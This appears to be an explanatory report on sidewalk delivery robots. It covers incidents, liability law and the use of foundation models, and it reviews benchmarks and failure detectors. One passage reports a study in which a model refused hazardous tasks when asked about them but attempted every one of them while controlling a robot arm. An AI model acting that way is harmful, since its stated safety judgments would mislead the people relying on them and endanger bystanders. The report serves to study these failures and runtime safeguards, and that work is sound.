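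For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed a delivery-robot pilot on public sidewalks in Pittsburgh and interviewed passersby. They saw robots distract and obstruct people, but they also saw people help robots that could not move. People who knew little about the robots made up stories about the robots' purpose. The study does not show how common these reactions are in other cities.

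In Chicago, strangers have freed robots from snow. Serve also designs its robots to use help from passersby on ordinary trips. In Glendale, a robot displayed the message "Push crosswalk button for me?" and thanked the person who did. This probably works well on a busy street, but on an empty one the robot may wait a long time for help.

Help from strangers can also hide failures. Suppose robots get stuck on 2% of trips and passersby free half of them before the company has to intervene. The company would then record interventions on only 1% of trips. In a neighborhood with few pedestrians, the same robots would need about twice as much help from staff.

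Other people attack robots. Somebody flipped three Serve robots in Chicago in December 2025, one of them during a delivery. In July 2025, workers recovered a Coco robot from a canal. City records don't show how it got there, though the Chicago Tribune described it as another apparent attack. Serve's robots can request help from a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the street when they are stuck or under attack, according to the Miami Herald.

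For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues let children interact freely with a robot in a Japanese shopping mall over 13 days and interviewed those who seriously mistreated it, for example by hitting it. They obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Most of the children said they did it out of curiosity about how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing. The researchers interviewed only children who had attacked the robot, so the study can't show how many children would. It is also weak evidence about the motives of adults who flip a delivery robot at night, who may be angry, drunk or bored.

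Organized opponents have different aims. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, said that the shelter crashes showed the robots "should be sent packing". Better glass detection may ease Robertson's fear for his children, but much of the opposition, including the motion in Vancouver, concerns jobs and companies' use of public space, and would remain even if the robots never made a mistake.

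### Who is liable in the United States

State law decides most of these cases. An injured pedestrian can sue the company running the robot for negligence, for example because a remote operator should have stopped it, or sue the manufacturer over a defect. With sidewalk robots, the same company often makes and runs them. An injured warehouse worker usually receives workers' compensation without proving fault. In return, the worker normally cannot sue the employer but may still sue the robot's manufacturer.

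States differ on what happens when the injured person was partly at fault. Suppose a man who wasn't looking trips over a robot, and his losses come to $100,000. If a jury assigns him 30% of the blame, he can recover $70,000 in either Illinois or Arizona. If it assigns him 60%, he can recover $40,000 in Arizona but nothing in Illinois, which bars recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault.

Winning a lawsuit also requires evidence about the robot, and the company holds most of it. Courts can order the company to hand over logs and video, as they may in the Arizona case. But lawsuits are expensive, so someone who needed only a few stitches will often accept a settlement instead, and the public never learns what caused the injury.

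American evidence rules encourage companies to make repairs. Federal courts and most states generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety fix to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Serve could therefore slow its robots near bus shelters without much fear that a lawyer would use the change as evidence of fault.

Insurance also matters because a young company may be unable to pay a large judgment. Florida requires delivery robot operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability coverage, which one serious injury could exhaust.

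### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under both the new directive and the 1985 one it replaces, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety. These rules suit robots whose behavior changes long after the sale.

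It also makes evidence easier to get. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which arguably describes a robot entering a crossing on red. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

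These rules do not cover the bus passengers in Tallinn, because the robot was already in use in October 2026. Passengers can still bring claims under the older product rules or Estonian law. National law still governs claims that an operator was careless, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, governs what companies may sell. It probably covers most sidewalk robots, because they are too slow to fall under the EU's approval system for cars. Unless an autonomous mobile machine works in an enclosed area, it must be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. A remote supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but could not move a robot whose motor had failed on a railway track.

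For some self-learning machines, the regulation also requires companies to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. The records are for authorities checking compliance, so an injured person would still need a court order to see them. Under the new liability directive, courts presume that a robot was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, including a rule in the regulation.

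## What the record implies for robots controlled by foundation models

The new European rules are arriving while robot makers change the software those rules have to cover. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can replace much of the usual chain of separate programs, and a general-purpose AI model can now operate a robot by writing code for it. Such models can recognize far more things than a detector trained on people, cars and dogs, but several of the documented failures had little to do with recognition.

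Sidewalk delivery companies are moving toward foundation models. Serve announced in August 2025 that it was buying Vayu Robotics, a startup that develops foundation models for robot navigation. Two months later, Coco set up a research laboratory under Bolei Zhou, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use the data its robots had collected. Neither company appears to have published how much of an ordinary trip such a model now controls, or how the model's accident record compares with the older software's.

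### From images and an instruction to movement

A VLA takes in one or more camera images, an instruction in ordinary language, and measurements of the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, describe its output as a probability for each possible sequence of movements,

$$p(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+m}]$$

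where *o<sub>t</sub>* is everything the model receives at time *t* and *A<sub>t</sub>* is a short run of commands called an action chunk. The robot carries out one chunk, takes new images, and the cycle repeats.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) first turns small patches of the images and pieces of the instruction into lists of numbers. A large network, usually trained on images and text from the internet, then combines them. That training is why a VLA may respond sensibly to the word "mug" when the mug in front of it looks unlike any in its robot training data. A final stage produces the commands. Engineers train this stage mostly on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so a VLA largely imitates what those people did.

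OpenVLA, an openly available model that many researchers test, issues seven numbers at each step. Three move the robot's hand, three turn it, and one controls the gripper. The model picks each number from a fixed list of values between −1 and 1, much as a language model picks the next word. For the first six, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, give the rule that turns a chosen value *u* into a command:

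$$a = q_{01} + \frac{u+1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

Here *q*<sub>01</sub> and *q*<sub>99</sub> are the ends of the range that contains all but the most extreme 2% of commands in the training data. With a hypothetical range of −2 to 2 centimeters, a *u* of 0.5 would move the hand 1 centimeter.

The same rule would limit a delivery robot. If its training data contained only gentle braking, no value of *u* would make the model command an emergency stop, so another program would have to do it.

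### Robots run by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them, look at the results and try again. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected eight such agents to simulated robots and let the agents choose how to control them. An agent could send commands one batch at a time and check the cameras in between, write a program to control the robot, or train a new neural network for the job.

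In one test, Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, had to move a mug. It worked out from depth images that the mug was 9 centimeters wide, too wide for the gripper, so it gripped the rim with one finger inside, which nobody had to program it to do. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was controlling a robot that was carrying sheets of plywood. It drove the robot backwards and sideways with a single command and did not check the cameras while the robot moved. The robot hit a curb and tipped over.

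The full exam has 1,156 tasks and 47 robots, but the main results come from 456 hard tasks. The researchers ran many of these in two versions. In the easier version, the agent could read the exact state of the simulated world and restart without limit. In the harder version, it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, one try. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of 391 tasks in the easier version and 30% of the same tasks in the harder one.

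In further runs with GPT-6 Astra, giving the agent the exact position of every object raised its success rate from 28% to 45%. The starting point was 28% instead of 30% because these runs used a timed version of some tasks. Letting the agent start again or return to a saved moment instead raised the rate to 53%, and both together raised it to 68%. A robot working among people can't go back and try again after it knocks someone down.

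The simulated world normally paused while an agent was thinking, but the researchers also ran 54 tasks without the pause. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of these tasks with the pause and 17 without it. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 15 to 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 10 to 4.

### Mistakes that a success score hides

Rasouli and colleagues studied the VLA that won a 2025 competition in simulated housework. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 chores, and noted what went wrong. Failed grasps were the most common problem. The robot also often hit furniture and containers it was not handling, although the rooms were fairly uncluttered. Sometimes it mixed up two chores, putting chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

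The competition's score would miss many of the collisions because it considers only where things end up. If a chore has *N* goals, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when goal *i* is met and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Rasouli and colleagues multiplied each *g<sub>i</sub>* by two more terms. One becomes 0 if the robot leaves the object badly tilted, and the other becomes 0 if the robot drops it on the way. In one kitchen chore, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, which scored 0.75 without the added terms. With them, the score fell to 0.50 because the robot had dropped the mixer.

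Across 20 chores, the winner's average fell only from 0.256 to 0.239 under the stricter rule. The small drop is weak evidence of careful handling, because the robot often failed before it had a chance to put anything down badly. On average, it still mishandled 0.53 of the objects it was supposed to move per task and knocked over or displaced 0.35 others. A delivery company that counted only completed orders would similarly miss harm done along the way, such as a robot forcing a wheelchair user off a ramp before delivering lunch on time.

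### Changed light, viewpoints and tasks

Researchers test distribution shift directly by running the same task twice and changing one thing. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, this way on four simulated kitchen tasks. With nothing changed, the model succeeded in 59 of 80 runs. The table gives its successes out of 80 after each change.

| What changed | Mild | Medium | Strong |
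|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees | 59 | 44 | 48 |
| Robot's starting position and angle shifted | 53 | 47 | 38 |
| Images blurred | 44 | 18 | 0 |

At the strongest dimming setting, ten successful runs became failures and eight failed runs became successes. The model was sensitive to the light, but the total number of successes barely changed because the two effects nearly cancelled out. Turning a camera by a few degrees, as a minor knock might do on a real robot, reduced successes by about a quarter.

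These results come from one model on tasks it could already do fairly well. The researchers tried 16 tasks and kept the four on which it succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. They also tried two other VLAs, but these had only one and two successes in 40 unchanged runs, too few to show whether changes made performance worse.

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had twelve VLAs attempt each of 270 simulated scenes 50 times. The models succeeded in 32.9% of runs when the task was of a kind covered by their training, and in 7.2% when the objects, layout or combination of steps was new. SimpleVLA-RL, which had a reported score of 99.1% on a standard test, averaged 8.0% here. A high score on familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model will succeed in the open world.

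The models' average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three. The three categories affected what the robot saw, where things were, and how its movements were carried out. A rainy sidewalk can disturb all three at once.

### Hazards that the instruction does not mention

A customer who orders lunch doesn't mention the railway tracks a delivery robot may have to cross. *SayDo* (2026) includes tests like this, in which the request is harmless but leaves out the source of danger. In an example from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a request to wipe a power strip becomes dangerous when the robot picks up a wet cloth.

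Asking a model whether a task is safe may not reveal what it will do when it controls a robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested this with a cheap robot arm. When the model was shown the scene and asked before the arm moved, it declined all 15 hazardous requests and none of the 15 harmless ones. When it was controlling the arm, it attempted all 15 hazardous tasks. It completed four, and the other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy.

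The model's notes help to explain this. While acting, it named the hazardous object in its first message in all 15 trials, but mentioned the harm in only three. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but a difference of 15 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that yes-or-no safety questions do not adequately test whether a model understands a hazard, and introduces 1,632 test cases that also require the model to choose a safe response.

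The safety suite in Wang and colleagues' *Embodied First Exam* grades agents only on what physically happens in the simulation. It pairs hazardous requests with similar harmless ones, so an agent can't pass by refusing everything. In some tasks the hazard is hidden or appears only after the work has begun. The most capable agent, GPT-6 Astra, was not reliably the safest. It failed 13 of the 50 hard tests in this suite that at least one other agent solved, more than in any other suite, though some of this may be luck because each agent had only one attempt.

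Stating safety rules explicitly may help. The three strongest agents succeeded in at least 60% of their attempts in only one group of sensor-only tests, and the instructions for that group stated the safety rules. The group had only seven tests, which may also have been easier for other reasons.

### Why these figures are not accident rates

These percentages don't estimate how often a delivery robot would fail on the street. The researchers chose tasks to separate good models from bad ones, and most of the tasks involve arms handling objects. A failure, such as not picking up a book, is usually harmless. Companies also restrict where their robots go and employ people who can step in.

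At list prices, one sensor-only attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $27 on average, more than most restaurant lunches, so a delivery company would probably use a smaller model trained for sidewalks. That model could be better at driving but worse at everything else.

The figures could also overstate a robot's safety, because most of the simulated scenes contain no toddler who changes direction and no driver who brakes hard to avoid the robot. The tests are most useful for comparing conditions, such as one attempt against many or a clear image against a blurred one.

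### Which documented failures a foundation model might prevent

If Starship's explanation is right, the robot in Tallinn had to pick out the correct lamp beside a lit advertisement and then determine in the dark that it was red. A foundation model would probably help with the first step. It could tell the advertisement from a traffic light and use other clues, such as a bus that was not slowing down.

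A foundation model would help much less with the color, because no model can recover a color that overexposure has washed out of the picture. Taking a second image with a shorter exposure would be cheaper and work better. The dimming test gives little reassurance here, because it reduced the simulated light without adding glare. A model that learned from people might also learn to cross on red when the road looks clear, as pedestrians often do.

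Foundation models have the most to offer in recognizing a railway or an accident. Ordinary detectors find only the kinds of objects on their list, and a company may not have listed rails or a person lying on the ground. A foundation model can describe both. When the Coco robot with the broken hardware was stuck on the track in Miami, such a model could have alerted the operator at once that the robot was on a railway and that somebody had to warn the train company, though it could not have moved the robot.

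The result with the cheap arm suggests how to use this ability. The software could stop the robot after any jolt and prompt the model with a separate question, such as whether anybody nearby has fallen, instead of relying on the model to account for safety while driving. A robot standing still on a sidewalk can wait a few seconds for the answer. In Arizona, a correct answer could have prevented the second reversal toward Trudy Perez. In Tallinn, the model would have had to infer possible injuries inside a bus from its hard braking, which is harder but plausible.

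Foundation models can only partly help robots avoid clear glass. A pane would still reflect little light, but a model can recognize a bus shelter from its roof, bench and advertisement, and infer that it has walls. Coco's operator could presumably have made the same inference, but still steered the robot through the shelter. As with the railway, the software would have to query the model at the right moment. A freestanding pane outside a café offers fewer clues. VLAs also have trouble judging distance, and Rasouli and colleagues found that depth errors were common even with solid household objects.

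A foundation model would probably have been the wrong tool for handling the K5's skid on loose brick. The robot needed to compare its wheel and gyroscope readings many times a second, which a small conventional program does well. A general model might have helped earlier, during a site visit, by noticing the loose paving and the steps and suggesting another route. In the simulated exam, losing balance was the most common visible failure for humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled robots with arms, so large models have not eliminated this problem.

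Speed is also a weakness. In tests by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a newer version of GR00T needed 54 milliseconds to produce each action chunk, and the robot took 400 milliseconds to carry it out. If a child steps out just after the robot has taken its images, the next set comes 0.4 seconds later and the next commands 0.054 seconds after that. A sidewalk robot with the same timing would travel

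$$4.9 \times 0.454 \approx 2.2 \text{ meters}$$

at 11 miles per hour before its brakes received a command, or 0.8 meters at 4 miles per hour. Shorter chunks would reduce the delay but require more computing. A separate sensor that can interrupt a chunk would reduce it further.

Coding agents think far too slowly to catch a falling object, so in real-time tasks they nearly always handed control to a program. In one badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that tracked the shuttlecock and swung the racket, improved it whenever play paused, and won 11–4. A sidewalk robot could work well with a similar division, using fast, simple software to brake and a slower model to decide where to go.

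At the Henn na Hotel, a current language model could have answered guests' questions about flights and the theme park, and it would have been more likely to recognize a snore. But better recognition would have been irrelevant to the charger fire at Andover or the arm in Goseong.

### Detectors that warn before a failure

A second program can try to predict failures that would otherwise come without warning. Many such detectors monitor a VLA's internal activations while it runs. Researchers record successful and failed runs, then train a small network to recognize the activation patterns that come before a failure.

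Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They reasoned that a detector trained on the aftermath would learn to recognize a bowl that had already been dropped, when its purpose is to help prevent the drop. The detector adds 0.12 milliseconds to each step, so it hardly slows the robot. In one demonstration with a real arm, it predicted that the gripper would miss a mushroom. The software paused the arm and moved it toward the mushroom, and the grasp succeeded.

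The researchers also set the alarm threshold so that, with high probability, false alarms would stay below one limit and early detections above another. On familiar tasks, both limits held whenever the method produced a threshold. In 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the limits, it produced none because the data could not support them. This is useful because a company would learn before launch that its detector was not good enough.

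The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, and distribution shift undermines that assumption. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of the set-ups with a threshold, and the limit on early detections held in 57% to 90%. On the real robot, the score for early detection fell from 47.6 out of 100 on familiar tasks to 25.8 on unfamiliar ones. Random alarms would score about 20.

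*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a failure detector can score very well and still raise too many warnings. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. In the failed runs, the detector scored a moment shortly before the failure higher than a randomly chosen other moment about 97% of the time. But with a threshold set on runs with normal images, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings in each of those runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA fails many normal runs, but an operator would soon start ignoring them.

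The detector's 97% is probably too high as well, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions. When they shook the image instead of covering it, the figure dropped to 69%, where chance is 50%.

A simpler alarm, raised whenever the scene looks unfamiliar, would have been wrong more than half the time in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They ran OpenVLA 1,400 times with changes to the background, light, layout or other conditions, and it succeeded in 751 of the runs. Their method first checks whether the scene is unfamiliar and then estimates the risk of failure from how the robot is moving. After 60 of a maximum 220 actions, it gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one in about 85% of comparisons.

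But the first check missed 27.5% of the changes in light and 39% of the changes in layout. When that check finds nothing unusual, the system does not estimate risk. This resembles the problem at the Tallinn crossing, where misreading the signal may also have disabled the robot's check for traffic.

False alarms become a bigger problem as robots get better. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how often an alarm is right:

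$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,T}{\pi\,T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here *π* is the share of runs that fail, *T* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and *F* the share of successful runs that also trigger one. In the tests, the rule guaranteed that at least 58% to 71% of alarms would be real on familiar tasks. The tests included harder tasks to collect enough failures. As an invented example, suppose that one delivery in 1,000 fails, and that a detector catches 90% of failures but also goes off on 5% of successful deliveries. Only one alarm in 57 would then be real.

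A warning system may still be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. A fleet of 800 robots making ten trips a day each would produce about 400 false alarms and catch seven of the eight real failures. If each alarm took 20 seconds to review, the whole day's alarms would take a little over two hours. It is less clear whether a person could respond in time, since only software could act on a warning that came half a second before a collision.

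The software also has to choose what to do after a warning. The robot arm in the mushroom test could pause safely above a table, but a delivery robot that paused at every warning might stop on a curb ramp or in the middle of a crossing.

### One model across a fleet

Robots in a fleet already share software, so one fault can affect several at once, as when Coco robots clustered on a Chicago sidewalk after a single deployment error. A foundation model can spread a fault across companies, because several may build on the same model. The two best entries in the housework competition both started from a VLA called π<sub>0.5</sub>, and they did well and badly on many of the same chores. Some of that overlap may be because certain chores are hard, but customers who bought robots from different makers could reasonably expect the results to differ more.

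Even models from different companies fail together more often than chance would suggest. In the sensor-only version of the exam, GPT-6 Astra failed 66% of the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 75% and Gemini 4 Argon failed 76%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail the same task

$$0.66 \times 0.75 \times 0.76 \approx 38\%$$

of the time. In fact all three failed 52% of the tasks. When two of them failed the same task, they also tended to fail at the same stage of it, in 56% of cases on average, compared with 31% expected by chance.

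A second model from another company is useful as a backup, but less useful than its own error rate implies, because the two models' errors overlap. Difficult tasks cause much of this overlap, and the same would be true on a street, where a dark crossing or a clean pane of glass is difficult for any model.

Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one repair can reach every robot. Xiao and colleagues took scenes that all 12 of their VLAs had failed, trained π<sub>0.5</sub> further on some of them, and tested it on others. Its success on the held-out tasks rose by 72.4 points, and its robustness under a chosen combination of disturbances rose by 31.8. Training on single disturbances had raised robustness by only 10.9 points. A sidewalk robot company could do the same with crossings at night if it first found out which crossings caused failures.

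Retraining also makes regression testing more important, because the same weights in a single network may affect both how the robot reads traffic signals and how it brakes. Those tests need many repetitions. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning housework model with its published settings, its scores on three chores differed from the official ones by more than 27 points. They suspected that small differences in how the simulator drew light and shadow were the cause. Even without such differences, a model that succeeds half the time can easily succeed anywhere from two to eight times in ten runs, so ten runs before an update and ten after would reveal only a drastic change.

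Some safeguards can run outside the model. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system called Thea that measures the free space in four directions before the robot moves. If the model commands a longer movement than the space allows, a fixed program shortens it, and if there is no room in any direction, the program blocks the movement. The model cannot bypass this check. However, the check depends on accurate distance measurements, and a sensor that measures through a clean pane of glass would overestimate the free space.
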